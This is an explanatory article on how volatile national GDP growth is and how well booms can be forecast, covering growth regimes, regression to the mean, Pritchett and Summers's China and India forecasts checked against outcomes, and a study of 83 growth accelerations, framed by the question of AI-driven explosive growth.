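# Volatility of National GDP Growth and the Predictability of Explosive Growth

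## How growth and its swings are measured

Economic growth is the increase over time in the quantity of goods and services that an economy produces. Economists usually state it as a yearly percentage, which in most countries varies a lot. An economy might grow 6% one year and 1% the next, and occasionally it shrinks. Countries also move between long spells of fast growth, stagnation and decline. Whether anyone can predict these changes matters because governments plan pensions and climate policy using growth forecasts that reach decades ahead. It also matters because some economists and AI researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could raise the growth of the world economy from about 3% a year to more than 30%. No such rise has ever happened, so the evidence on whether people would foresee one has to come from smaller changes in growth.

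### Output, growth and compounding

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the monetary value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period, usually a quarter or a year. Only final goods and services count, so the flour that a baker buys is not counted a second time in addition to the bread. GDP also leaves out some work. *Gross Domestic Product*, an explainer by Callen for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gives the example of a loaf that a baker makes for his own family, which doesn't add to GDP as a loaf sold to a customer would. Nominal GDP is measured at current prices, so it rises with inflation even if output does not. Statisticians remove price changes with an index called a deflator to get real GDP. Growth rates normally refer to real GDP.

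GDP per capita, or output per person, is a better measure of living standards than total GDP. The World Bank series behind Our World in Data's *Annual growth of GDP per capita* divides GDP by the midyear population and keeps it in the country's own currency at constant prices, so exchange rate movements do not show up as growth. An economy that grows 5% while its population grows 3% has raised output per person by about 2%.

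Gross world product (GWP) is the total real output of all countries. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) splits GWP growth into population growth, catch-up by poorer countries, and growth in output per person at the frontier, the countries with the most advanced technology and highest income. Output per person at the frontier has grown about 2% a year since 1900.

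Growth compounds because each year's percentage increase applies to the previous year's output. At a constant annual growth rate g, output after T years is (1 + g)^T times its starting level, and it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. For low rates, the doubling time is approximately 70 divided by the growth rate in percent.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after 15 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
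| 2% | 35 years | 1.35 |
| 5% | 14.2 years | 2.08 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.18 |
| 15% | 5.0 years | 8.14 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51.2 |

Raising annual growth from 10% to 30% triples the rate but makes output after fifteen years about twelve times as large. At such speeds, some people find doubling times easier to grasp than percentages. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a slow AI "takeoff", in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% growth a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff involves growth roughly six times the world economy's present rate.

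### One country over ten years

Suppose output per person in a country grows by 7, 9, 4, 8, 7, 3, −1, 2, 0 and 1 percent in ten successive years. The average is 4%. Volatility is the standard deviation of the yearly rates, calculated by squaring each year's distance from the average, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Here it is 3.4 percentage points.

That number is correct but rather misleading, because the country has passed through two growth regimes, spells of several years or longer in which growth varies around one stable average. Growth averages 7% with a volatility of 1.7 points in the first five years, and 1% with a volatility of 1.4 points in the last five. About four fifths of the variance over the decade comes from the move between regimes, and the rest comes from swings within them.

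*Understanding Patterns of Economic Growth* (Pritchett, 2000) uses "volatility" for swings around a trend and "instability" for shifts of the trend itself. A country that swings widely around a steady trend can have the same standard deviation of growth as one that has two calm periods on different trends. Average growth rates also hide these differences. Côte d'Ivoire's output per person grew 3.1% a year from 1960 to 1980 and then shrank 4.1% a year until 1992, for an average of 0.22%. Neighbouring Senegal stagnated throughout and averaged 0.18%.

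Persistence is the extent to which growth in one period predicts growth in the next. Economists measure it by fitting a line across many countries that relates each country's later growth to its earlier growth. If the slope is 1, a country growing 5 points faster than average is expected to keep doing so, and if it is 0, past growth doesn't help predict later growth. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) estimated persistence from one decade to the next at close to 0.3. If persistence is 0.3 and world growth averages 2%, the best guess for the invented country's growth at the end of year five would have been 2 + 0.3 × (7 − 2) = 3.5%, half its recent rate.

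This pull towards the average is called regression to the mean. Unusually fast growth tends to be partly due to luck, which does not reliably repeat. This is a tendency over many cases, but the invented country fell further, to 1%. The same thing happens on a smaller scale from year to year. Growth dropped from 9% in the second year to 4% in the third without a change of regime, then rose to 8%, so a forecaster who took the drop as the end of the boom would have been two years early.

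### Noise and regimes

Yearly swings matter less over longer horizons because good and bad years partly cancel. If the swings are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation of average growth over T years is about σ/√T. With a volatility of 4 percentage points, the standard deviation is 4 points for next year's growth, 2 points for average growth over the next four years and 1 point for average growth over the next sixteen.

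Uncertainty about the regime does not cancel in this way. Suppose the same country is in either a 2% regime or a 6% regime, with even odds, and will stay there. The forecaster's central guess is 4%, and the standard deviation of the unknown average, call it τ, is 2 points. Every future year shares that unknown average, so a longer horizon does nothing to reduce it. Together the two give

standard deviation of average growth over T years ≈ √(σ²/T + τ²)

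which is 4.5 points for one year, 2.8 for four years and 2.2 for sixteen, and never falls below 2. After sixteen years output has grown to 1.37 times its starting level in the slow regime and 2.54 times in the fast one, and the yearly noise is by then a side issue. The floor holds for as long as the regime does. If the country switched back and forth many times within the forecast period, the regimes would start to average out as well, only much more slowly than the yearly noise.

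Noise also makes it harder to tell which regime a country is in. *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility* (2026) includes a model of this for consumption growth rather than GDP growth. Consumption grows 2.3% a year on average in good times and shrinks 6.8% in slumps, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points in both regimes. Good times have a 97.8% chance of continuing into the next period, and slumps have a 51.6% chance. People in the model see the growth figures but never the regime. Suppose that last year was certainly a good one and consumption now falls by 3%. A fall of that size is more typical of a slump, but slumps start so rarely that Bayes' rule still gives a 96% probability that good times have continued. After a fall of 5%, the probability is 78%.

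Even when nobody suspects a change of regime, average growth has to be estimated from a limited past. *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (Müller and Watson, 2016) uses data from 1947 to 2014 to calculate ranges that should contain average US growth per person with 67% probability. The range is 1.1% to 3.0% a year over the next ten years and 1.5% to 2.4% over the next 75. Its width falls from 1.9 points to 0.9, whereas the square-root rule alone would give 0.7. Most of the difference probably comes from uncertainty about the true average, since with a long-run standard deviation of 2.6 points, 68 years of data determine the mean only to within about 0.3 points either way. The rule also holds only if yearly swings are independent. If a good year makes another good year more likely, the noise shrinks more slowly, and if economies make up lost ground after a slump, it shrinks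 faster. Müller and Watson found that the US data fit either pattern reasonably well, as long as the persistence is slight.

Volatility can change too. The standard deviation of yearly growth in US GDP per person was 7.8 percentage points in 1901–46 and 2.4 in 1947–2014. Müller and Watson imagine a forecaster in 1946 who applies a standard formula to the earlier figures and gets a 67% range of 0.1% to 3.7% a year for growth over 1947–92. If the forecaster had known how much volatility would fall after the war, the range would have been 1.3% to 2.4%. Actual growth was 2.1%, inside both ranges, so in this case the forecaster's range was wider than necessary.

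Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested ranges of this kind against roughly 150 years of history. For each year from 1918 onwards, they fitted six simple models to the data up to then and checked how often the ranges contained what followed. A well-calibrated 68% range should do so 68% of the time. For growth per person in 17 countries and other series without long drifts, a model that links each year's value to the previous one did fairly well. Half of its success rates lay between 61% and 80% at ten years and between 53% and 78% at 25 years. At 50 years no model was well calibrated. That last result rests on little data, because 150 years contain barely two separate 50-year test periods per country and the same world wars hit most of the countries. The 17 countries are also rich today, so they are a favourable sample.

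Poorer countries have more of both kinds of uncertainty. In Pritchett's data, which cover 111 countries from 1960 to about 1992, the median volatility of yearly growth is 5.9 points in developing countries and 2.7 in industrial ones. Pritchett also looked for the single year that best divides each country's record into two trends. Growth before and after that year differed by 3.4 points on average in developing countries, and by more than 3 points in 55 of the 111 countries. Some of this must be noise, because the method finds a dividing year even for countries whose trend never changed. By the square-root rule, a country with a volatility of 5.9 points and a constant average would typically show a gap of about 2 points between two sixteen-year halves, and choosing the dividing year to fit the data widens that gap. Chance could explain a good part of the 3.4 points, though probably not all.

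*An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) provides better evidence for lasting shifts. It uses data on output per person in 113 countries between 1900 and 2017 and filters out movements shorter than about 15 years, including business cycles. Large swings remain, such as India's acceleration from the 1970s and several reversals in Argentina. The model's forecast ranges for the next hundred years are very wide, even though it pools information across all the countries.

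### Explosive growth and earlier peaks

Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of gross world product (GWP) above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate, and asks whether it will occur by 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, instead call growth explosive when real GWP in some year exceeds 130% of its highest value in any earlier year. They also require figures from statistical agencies that work at least as well as today's best and count new products properly. Counting new products matters because an economy growing that fast would presumably sell many that did not exist a few years earlier.

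Erdil and Besiroglu chose the earlier maximum to exclude a crash with a quick recovery. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 70 and output was back at 95 a year later, growth in the recovery year would be 36%, which passes a plain 30% test. But output would still be 5% below the old maximum. To count as explosive, it would have to reach 130, which from 70 takes growth of 86% in one year. The exclusion makes sense because people still have their skills after a crash and nobody has to reinvent the machines, so output can rise very fast without the economy doing anything it could not do before. The argument about AI concerns new capacity, chiefly from machines that can do the work of people.

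The same idea is useful for single countries. Peak-relative growth is growth measured from the highest earlier level of output, so recovery from a slump does not count. If a war cuts a country's output from 100 to 60 and output then grows 20% a year for three years, it reaches 72, 86 and 104. Ordinary statistics show a three-year boom, but peak-relative growth is zero for the first two years and about 4% in the third. A weakness of this measure is that the earlier peak may have been a fluke. If a wartime production drive or an oil price spike inflated the peak, years of sound growth afterwards count as zero.

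### Start, speed and duration

Predicting a boom can mean predicting when a fast-growth regime will start, how fast growth will be once it has started, or how long it will last, and a forecaster may do well at one of these and badly at the others. In the invented country, forecasters before year one did not know whether or when growth would pick up. By the end of year five, they had five yearly figures with a volatility of 1.7 points, which was enough to estimate the regime's average growth rate to within a point, but not to tell that the regime was about to end.

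The square-root rule helps predict only the speed of growth, and only after a regime has been running for a while. Predicting when a regime will start or end takes other evidence. Misjudging how long it will last can also lead to large errors in the predicted size of the economy. An economy that grows 10% a year for five years ends up 1.6 times as large, while one that grows 5% a year for fifteen years ends up 2.1 times as large.

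Both definitions of explosive growth specify a growth rate, and Davidson's question also sets a date by which that growth must start. Neither requires it to last more than one year. One year of 30% growth would enlarge the world economy about as much as nine years at the present rate, while fifteen such years would make it 51 times as large.

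## China and India: whether fast growth lasts

Output per person in China grew 8.7% a year between 1978 and 2013, an almost nineteenfold rise, according to FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for China*, a World Bank series. India's boom started later and was slower. Pritchett and Summers put Indian growth at 2.1% a year from 1950 to 1993, about the world average, then at 4.2% until 2002 and 6.3% until 2010. By the early 2010s, official forecasters mostly expected both countries to keep growing by 5% to 7% a year per person. Pritchett and Summers called this enthusiasm "Asiaphoria" and argued that the experience of other countries gave little support for it. They also published their own forecasts, and more than ten years of data are now available to test them.

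### Growth in one decade and the next

Their argument builds on a paper that the two had written with others twenty years earlier. *Good Policy or Good Luck?* (Easterly, Kremer and colleagues, 1993) compared growth in output per worker across the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s in about 115 countries. The correlation between a country's growth in one decade and in the next was only 0.1 to 0.3, and it fell by half when five economies (Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Botswana) were excluded. Most of the factors that economists used to explain growth, such as education and political stability, were much more stable, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between decades. It is hard to see how such stable factors could explain such large changes in growth.

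Easterly and colleagues found that outside shocks explained part of the swings in growth. The most important were changes in the terms of trade (the prices of a country's exports relative to its imports). In the 1980s, a terms-of-trade gain worth 1% of GDP a year was associated with growth 0.85 percentage points faster. Shocks of all kinds, including wars and debt crises, explained somewhat more of the differences in growth than policy did in the 1980s, but less in the 1970s.

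Pritchett and Summers repeated the exercise with two more decades of data on GDP per capita from the Penn World Table, which covers most countries. In the table below, the slope is the persistence measure, and R² is the share of the differences in later growth that earlier growth explains.

| Decades compared | Correlation | Slope | R² | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s and 1960s | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 66 |
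| 1960s and 1970s | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 108 |
| 1970s and 1980s | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 142 |
| 1980s and 1990s | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 142 |
| 1990s and 2000s | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 142 |

Past growth therefore left about nine tenths of the differences unexplained. Averaging growth over longer periods helped a little, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.46 between successive twenty-year periods. Past growth was less predictive over longer gaps, and the correlation between growth in the 1970s and growth in the 2000s was −0.02.

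Low persistence has at least two possible explanations, which lead to different expectations for China. Suppose that each country has its own underlying growth rate, which its policies and institutions determine, and that every decade adds a random shock. Easterly and colleagues showed that persistence is then

p = σ_c² / (σ_c² + σ_s²)

where σ_c is the standard deviation of underlying growth rates across countries and σ_s is the standard deviation of the shocks. If p is one third, the shocks have twice the variance of the underlying differences. Even someone with a perfect measure of every country's policies could then explain only n / (n + (1 − p)/p) of the variance in growth over n decades. That comes to a third over one decade and 0.6 over three. In such a world, a boom is to a large extent luck, and the best forecast is a weighted average of the country's own past growth and the growth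 of everyone else.

The other explanation is that technology advances at one pace worldwide, and a country's policies and institutions determine how rich it becomes relative to the leading countries. A country below the income level that its policies and institutions can support grows faster than the world, then slows as it approaches that level. For example, a country that starts at a quarter of that level and closes a fifth of the gap (in logarithms) every decade will outgrow the world by 2.8 percentage points a year in the first decade and 2.2 in the second, so its boom fades slowly. Persistence can still be low over the whole sample if most countries are already near their level, because shocks then account for most of the differences in growth. Easterly and colleagues expected persistence to be high after a major policy reform, and suggested that this might be what happened in Botswana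 and the four East Asian economies. China, which began moving towards a market economy in the late 1970s, could be another such case.

### How booms end

Pritchett and Summers also examined individual booms. They used a statistical procedure that divides each country's record into spells of at least eight years with different average growth, and they listed every spell with growth above 6% a year. There were 28, with a median length of nine years. By 2010, 21 of them had ended. Only two gave way to even faster growth, in South Korea in 1982 and in China in 1991. Median growth in the next spell was 2.1% a year, roughly the world average. Some of the better-known cases were these:

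| Country | Years | Growth per year | Growth in the next spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1959–70 | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| South Korea | 1982–91 | 8.4% | 4.4% |
| Jordan | 1974–82 | 8.2% | −4.4% |
| Singapore | 1968–80 | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Greece | 1960–73 | 7.0% | 1.5% |
| Taiwan | 1962–94 | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| Thailand | 1987–95 | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| Ireland | 1987–2002 | 6.4% | 0.4% |

Some of this pattern comes from the method. A boom had to last at least eight years to be included, and a third of the completed ones lasted exactly eight, so the nine-year median is a poor guide to how long a typical burst of fast growth lasts. A slowdown had to be at least 3 percentage points to count as the end of a boom, which excludes countries that slowed less and raises the median slowdown of 4.65 points. China's growth has slowed by around 2.5 points since 2010, so its boom might not count as having ended.

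The list also suggests that some booms were more likely to last than others. It contains 26 booms if the back-to-back spells in South Korea and in China are each joined into one. After the eighth year, about 15% of the remaining booms ended each year. If every boom had faced that same risk, we would expect fewer than one of the 26 to reach 29 years, but three did, in South Korea, Taiwan and China. Three cases are not many, but they fit the idea that a few countries had unusually far to catch up.

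Pritchett and Summers use Brazil to show how badly a forecast can go wrong. Brazil's output per person grew 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980. Many people could have pointed to imbalances in the economy and warned of a recession, but according to Pritchett and Summers nobody in 1980 was predicting the 22 years of almost exactly zero growth per person that followed. Regression to the mean would have suggested a slowdown to around 3%. That forecast would have been closer than one that ignored regression to the mean, but still badly wrong.

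Pritchett and Summers note that almost no one predicted in 1991 that Japan's output per person would be only 12% higher twenty years later. Paul Samuelson's 1961 economics textbook gave the Soviet Union a substantial chance of overtaking the United States economically by the 1980s. This was a common view, based on extending recent growth rates, and it proved wrong. Around the early 2000s, by contrast, forecasters were very pessimistic about Africa, which then came to account for most of the world's fastest-growing countries.

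That last mistake fits another result. Excluding China and India, Pritchett and Summers found that the persistence of growth averaged 0.44 for countries growing faster than average and 0.07 for those growing more slowly. Knowing that a country is booming therefore helps somewhat in predicting its growth over the next decade or two, but knowing that it is in a slump barely helps. The difference had disappeared in the most recent forecasts they could test, so they were unsure whether it applied to China.

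### The forecasts for 2013 to 2033

To forecast growth in China and India, Pritchett and Summers fitted the following equation to 142 countries:

growth in the next decade = α + β × growth in the last decade + γ × ln(income per person)

The last term allows for catch-up. Using growth in 1990–2000 to predict growth in 2000–10, they estimated β at 0.33 and γ at −0.006, which means that a country with twice the income of another should grow about 0.4 points more slowly. They then used each country's growth in 2000–10, 9.7% a year in China and 6.0% in India, to forecast growth of 5.0% a year for China and 4.2% for India in 2013–23. China's lead of 3.7 points in past growth added 1.2 points to its forecast, and its higher income subtracted about 0.5.

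For the following decade, 2023–33, they used the forecasts themselves as the new "past" growth and raised income accordingly. This gave growth of 3.3% a year for China and 3.9% for India. China's forecast was higher than India's for the first decade, but it falls more in the second because China starts that round with growth further below its boom rate and with a higher income.

A second version covered all twenty years in one step and forecast growth of 3.9% a year for China and 3.0% for India, with a standard error of 1.6 points. Growth of 7% a year in China until 2033 would be about two standard errors above the forecast, and 9% would be about three. If both countries kept growing at their 2000–10 rates, their combined output in 2033 would be about $42 trillion higher than under regression to the mean, or about two and a half times the size of the American economy when the forecast was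 made.

Pritchett and Summers also let the persistence of growth depend on country size and found less persistence in large countries, contrary to the common argument that a giant economy should be steadier than a small one. This lowered their forecasts for the next ten years to around 3% for China and between 3.0% and 3.7% for India.

Other forecasters were more optimistic. The OECD forecast growth per person of 6.6% a year in China and 6.7% in India from 2011 to 2030. The World Bank and a Chinese government research centre expected Chinese output per worker to grow 8.3% a year in 2011–15, 7.1% in 2016–20 and 6.2% in 2021–25. The IMF expected 6.5% for China and 5.1% for India in 2014–18.

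Pritchett and Summers used the IMF's forecasts for 185 countries to check whether its optimism was specific to Asia. The slope of forecast growth on past growth was 0.48, whereas the slope of actual growth on past growth over a comparable earlier period was 0.26. Past growth explained 26% of the variation in the forecasts (the R²) and 4% of the variation in actual growth. The IMF therefore assumed that growth rates would persist much more than they had historically. Forecasts should be somewhat smoother than outcomes because nobody can forecast a shock, which explains part of the gap in R² but not the gap in the slope.

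### What happened

The actual growth figures below come from two FRED series, one for China and *Constant GDP per capita for India*, both of which run to 2024.

| Forecast | Period | China: forecast | China: actual | India: forecast | India: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pritchett and Summers | 2013–23 | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Growth stays as in 2000–10 | 2013–23 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
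| IMF | 2013–18 | 6.5% | 6.4% | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| OECD | 2011–30 | 6.6% | 5.8% to 2024 | 6.7% | 4.9% to 2024 |
| Pritchett and Summers | 2023–33 | 3.3% | 5.1% in 2024 | 3.9% | 5.6% in 2024 |

Over the first decade of the long-range forecasts for China, Pritchett and Summers's was the most accurate, narrowly ahead of the OECD's. They expected growth to fall 4.7 points from its rate in the 2000s, and it fell about 4. The World Bank's forecasts of output per worker were too high in all three of its periods. Output per person, a slightly different measure, grew 7.2% a year in 2010–15, 5.3% in 2015–20 and 5.5% in 2020–24. The IMF's five-year forecast was almost exactly right, while Pritchett and Summers's rate would have been 1.4 points too low over the same period. The versions of their forecast that allowed for country size missed China's growth by 2 points or more.

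India is harder to score because the two sets of data disagree about its growth in 2000–10. Pritchett and Summers missed by 0.7 points and simple extrapolation by 1.0, so regression to the mean appears to win narrowly. But the Penn World Table figures they used put India's growth in 2000–10 at 6.0% a year, while the series FRED carries today puts it at 5.0%. By the newer series, India did not slow down between the two decades, so extrapolating from 5.0% would have been right. The regression would have given about 3.9% from the same input, a full point too low, and this matters more for judging the method than its narrow win on the older figures.

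The pandemic also complicates the Indian figures. India's output per person grew 5.6% a year from 2013 to 2019, fell 6.7% in 2020 and rose 8.8% in 2021. Its growth from 2019 to 2024 averaged only 4.4% a year. Forecasters cannot foresee a shock like the pandemic, so the lower forecasts don't deserve much credit for being closer to the actual figures because of it.

So far, the forecasts for the second decade look too low for both countries. China's total GDP grew 5% in 2025 (chinadata.live, *GDP Growth Rate*) and 4.6% year on year in the first nine months of 2026 (Xinhua, *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3*, 2026). Growth was 5.0% in the first quarter, 4.3% in the second and 4.5% in the third, and the government's target for the year is 4.5% to 5% (Li, *China’s GDP expands 4.6% year-on-year in the first nine months of 2026*, 2026). Growth per person is now about the same or slightly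 higher, because the population is no longer growing. Both rates are more than a percentage point above the 3.3% that Pritchett and Summers forecast.

India's economy grew 7.9% from April to September 2026, up from 7.5% a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *India's GDP grows 7.9 pct in Q2 FY2026-27* (2026). With population growth a little under 1%, that is around 7% per person. These figures are not fully comparable with the older data because India's statistics ministry launched a new series in February 2026 with 2022–23 as its base year (Business Today, *India's real GDP rises 7.9% to ₹81.39 lakh crore in Q2 FY27*). Half a year is also a very short period, but there is no sign of a return to 3.9%.

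The forecast period has seven years left, and a sudden stop in growth would change the results. For the twenty-year forecasts to be exactly right, growth per person from 2024 to 2033 would have to average 1.8% in China and 0.6% in India. If China instead continues at 4.6%, its twenty-year average will be 5.2%, which is 1.3 percentage points, or less than one standard error, above the forecast.

### Forecast error and yearly noise

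A standard error of 1.6 points over twenty years is far more than yearly swings in growth would produce in China or India. From 1979 to 2013, yearly growth per person had a volatility of 2.7 points in both countries. If the swings were independent, they would give a twenty-year average a standard error of only 2.7/√20 = 0.6 points. Yearly noise therefore accounts for about one seventh of the variance (0.6²/1.6²). The rest must come from something else, chiefly from not knowing which growth regime the country will be in.

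Yearly noise accounts for more of the forecast error in other poor countries than in China. The median volatility in developing countries was 5.9 points in Pritchett's earlier data, which alone would give an error of 1.3 points over twenty years, most of the 1.6. The true contribution of noise is probably lower, because the 5.9 already includes some shifts between regimes, but a standard error estimated across all countries clearly combines very different cases. China's growth has been steady enough that yearly noise was never the main obstacle to forecasting it. Forecasters who knew that its output per person had grown by roughly 7% to 14% in every year since 1998 could predict growth in 2014 fairly well, but growth in 2030 much less well.

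The same arithmetic limits how much the outcome can show. Over ten years, noise of 2.7 points moves the average by 0.85 points. Pritchett and Summers missed both countries by about 0.7 points, less than noise alone would typically cause, so they were probably a bit lucky as well as right. Suppose that forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, which is if anything too narrow for a single decade. China's actual growth of 5.7% is then about 24 times as likely under a central forecast of 5.0% as under one of 9.7%, and about 13 times as likely as under one of 2%, a complete return to the world average. It is only 1.1 times as likely as under the OECD's forecast of 6.6%. China's first decade is therefore strong evidence against both extremes, but it hardly helps in choosing between 5.0% and 6.6%. India's decade adds little, partly because of the data problem and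 partly because the same pandemic hit both countries.

In an early draft of *Asiaphoria Meet Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers (2013) also warned that forecasters often extend the recent past too far into the future and are too certain that there will be no sudden breaks. The published version includes a thought experiment in which China's growth falls abruptly to 2% in March 2015 and stays there until 2023. They guessed that in that case the IMF's October 2014 forecast would have been 8%, with substantial confidence. China's growth actually declined gradually, from 7.1% in 2013 to 5.7% in 2019. The decade doesn't support their warning of a sudden break, but it doesn't refute it either, because they presented the break as a risk and explicitly not as their main forecast.

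### The case for catch-up

Some economists thought from the start that Pritchett and Summers were comparing China and India with the wrong countries. Paul Hubbard, then a doctoral candidate at the Australian National University, made this case in *Asiaphoria or Asiaphobia* (East Asia Forum, 2014). He noted that growth in both countries had been unusually consistent. American GDP had fallen in five of the years since 1980, while Chinese and Indian GDP had not fallen in any. (India's output per person fell once, by 1.1% in 1991.) He also argued that a regression across time cannot detect a structural break. A forecaster in the 1970s who expected China to return to the average would have completely missed the effect of its market reforms.

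The point about the 1970s is correct, and it is a serious limit of the method. The method could not have predicted the reforms of the late 1970s, but it cannot predict a bad political turn in the 2030s either. This is a reason to put a wide range around any forecast rather than a reason for optimism. Pritchett and Summers concentrate on how long accelerations last, which is a separate question from how they begin.

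Steady growth by itself gives little protection against a slowdown. In Pritchett and Summers's data, fast growth is a much stronger warning sign than middle income. They estimated the probability that a country is at or near a marked slowdown, given its income and recent growth. At China's 2011 income, it was 4.5% for a country with average growth and 14.4% for one growing as fast as China. Raising income to $20,000 per person, around where other economists had suspected a "middle-income trap", added only about 1 percentage point in either case.

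Hubbard's second argument was that China was still poor and had a lot left to copy. He thought that its institutions could support about two thirds of American productivity, and that growth would not settle at 2% or 3% any time soon. So far he has been right. Pritchett and Summers had used the example of Denmark, where extending the growth of 1.9% a year from before the First World War would have predicted income in 2010 to within about 1%. Hubbard objected that Denmark was already rich in 1910 and so was no guide to China. A reader commented below his article that he had missed the point. Denmark was easy to extrapolate because it was growing at close to the world average, so extrapolation and regression to the mean gave the same answer. For a country growing at 9%, they give very different ones.

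Lowy Institute's *Will Asia's rapid growth continue?* argues instead that serious forecasters don't extrapolate past growth. They expect poorer countries to converge on richer ones, which already implies that China will slow. This describes the IMF's forecast for China fairly well, but it fits the OECD's forecast for India badly, which had growth per person rising to 6.7% and staying there until 2030. It is also hard to reconcile with the high persistence of growth in the IMF's forecasts across 185 countries.

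The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, because the Pritchett and Summers equation already contains a catch-up term. For much of the period from 1980, the estimated effect of being poor on a country's growth was close to zero or slightly negative. In the most recent ten-year regressions, which start in 2001, the term added 1.5 percentage points to China's predicted growth and 2.0 to India's. Pritchett and Summers described this as historically atypical and were reluctant to rely on it. Using past growth alone, their estimates imply growth of about 4.3% a year for China in 2013–23 and 3.5% for India. Both figures are further from actual growth than the forecasts that include catch-up. On this evidence, from only two countries and one decade, catch-up was real and lasted longer than they feared.

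Pritchett and Summers' argument about Chinese politics has had less evidence to support it. They thought that a boom that depends on firms' relationships with particular officials could end abruptly if power changed hands. As evidence, they listed 22 countries that had been growing faster than 2% a year before a rapid move to democracy. Growth was slower afterwards in 21 of them, by 3.5 points on average. However, the list includes only countries that were already growing fast, and their main finding is that such countries tend to slow down anyway. With average growth of 4.8% before the transition and a persistence of 0.33, one would expect about 2.9% afterwards, and growth was actually 1.3%. So regression to the mean explains around half of the slowdown. China has had no such transition, so the decade since 2013 could not test whether political change explains the rest.

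A recent example of extrapolation is Asia Times' *Taking the other side of the anti India bet* (2025), which calculates India's future GDP per person if it kept growing at 7.2% a year. From $12,101 in 2025 (in international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries), it would reach $48,609 after two decades, about the present level of Hungary or Portugal. At the 5.0% a year that India averaged from 2013 to 2024, it would reach about $32,000. If growth instead started at 7.2% and fell toward a world average of 2%, with the persistence that Pritchett and Summers found for booms, expected growth would be 4.3% a year and GDP per person would reach about $28,000, a little less than China's now.

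## Eighty-three growth accelerations and the attempt to predict them

The forecasts for China and India were all made in the middle of a boom. *Growth Accelerations* (Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik, 2005) is the best-known attempt to predict when a boom will start. It lists every case since the 1950s in which a country moved into a lasting spell of much faster growth, then tests whether political change, economic reform or good fortune in world markets predicted these accelerations.

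### How the filter works

Hausmann and colleagues used output per person from the Penn World Table and left out countries with fewer than a million people or fewer than 20 years of data. For each country and each year t, they measured growth over the following seven years by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of output in years t to t+7. The line uses all eight yearly figures, so an odd year at either end matters less than it would in a simple comparison of the first year with the last. Year t can be the start of an acceleration if it meets three conditions:

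1. Growth from t to t+7 is at least 3.5% a year.
2. Growth from t to t+7 is at least 2 percentage points faster than growth from t−7 to t.
3. Output per person in year t+7 is at least as high as in any year up to t.

The condition on earlier output, like peak-relative growth, excludes mere recoveries.

Because the windows overlap, several consecutive years usually qualify as the start of a real take-off. Hausmann and colleagues fitted a line with a kink at each of these years and chose the year whose kink improved the fit the most (the highest F-statistic). A country can have more than one acceleration if the starts are more than five years apart. The method needs seven years of data on either side of a start, and the data begin in 1950, so the earliest possible start was 1957. The latest was 1992.

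Indonesia's growth in 1967 clearly qualifies as an acceleration. Its output per person shrank by 0.8% a year before 1967 and grew by 5.5% a year afterwards. The new rate is above the required 3.5%, and the gain of 6.3 percentage points is more than three times the required 2. Seven years of shrinking at 0.8% reduced output per person by about 5%, while seven years of growth at 5.5% raised it by more than 45%, so Indonesia also easily passed its earlier peak.

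The filter can only find accelerations in retrospect. If one began in 2026, nobody could confirm it until the output figures for 2033 were available.

### How common accelerations are

The filter found 83 accelerations. Growth rose by an average of 4.7 percentage points (the median was 4.0), which left output almost 40% higher at the end of the episode than it would otherwise have been. The list includes famous cases, such as South Korea in 1962 and China in 1978, but also many lesser-known ones. Africa had 20 accelerations but the lowest frequency of any region, at 1.9% a year against 4.9% in Asia.

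In the working paper version, Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik (2004) searched 110 countries, of which 60 had at least one acceleration. They left out the four years after each start, since the filter treats those years as part of the same episode. This left 3,097 country-years in which an acceleration could have begun, so the chance of one starting was 83 / 3,097, or 2.7% a year. At that rate, the probability of ten years without an acceleration is 0.973^10 = 0.76, so a country has about a one in four chance of at least one in a decade. The published article has slightly different figures (106 countries, 2,998 country-years and 2.8% a year), which also give about one in four.

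Hausmann and colleagues could follow 69 of the episodes for up to ten years after their first eight years. In 37, output per person kept growing by more than 2% a year, in 16 it grew more slowly, and in the other 16 it shrank.

They acknowledged that the thresholds were arbitrary. Five-year windows give 125 accelerations and ten-year windows give 37, so the yearly chance of an acceleration could be between roughly 1% and 4%. Changing the required growth rate or the required gain by half a percentage point matters less, giving between 67 and 93 episodes.

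### Reforms, regime changes and shocks

Hausmann and colleagues tested three possible predictors of growth accelerations. Economic reform meant that a country opened its economy, as measured by an index of features such as trade barriers, state marketing boards and black-market exchange rates. A political regime change was a move of at least three points on the Polity scale, which scores how democratic a government is, or a collapse of the regime. An external shock was a four-year rise in the terms of trade that was among the largest 10% in the sample.

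A useful signal should come before most accelerations and rarely appear when none follows. The table gives the share of accelerations that came after a signal and the share of signals that were false alarms, meaning that no acceleration followed.

| Signal | Accelerations that the signal preceded | Signals that an acceleration followed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic reform | 14.5% | 18.8% | 81.2% |
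| Political regime change | 49.4% | 13.9% | 86.1% |
| External shock | 27.5% | 5.2% | 94.8% |

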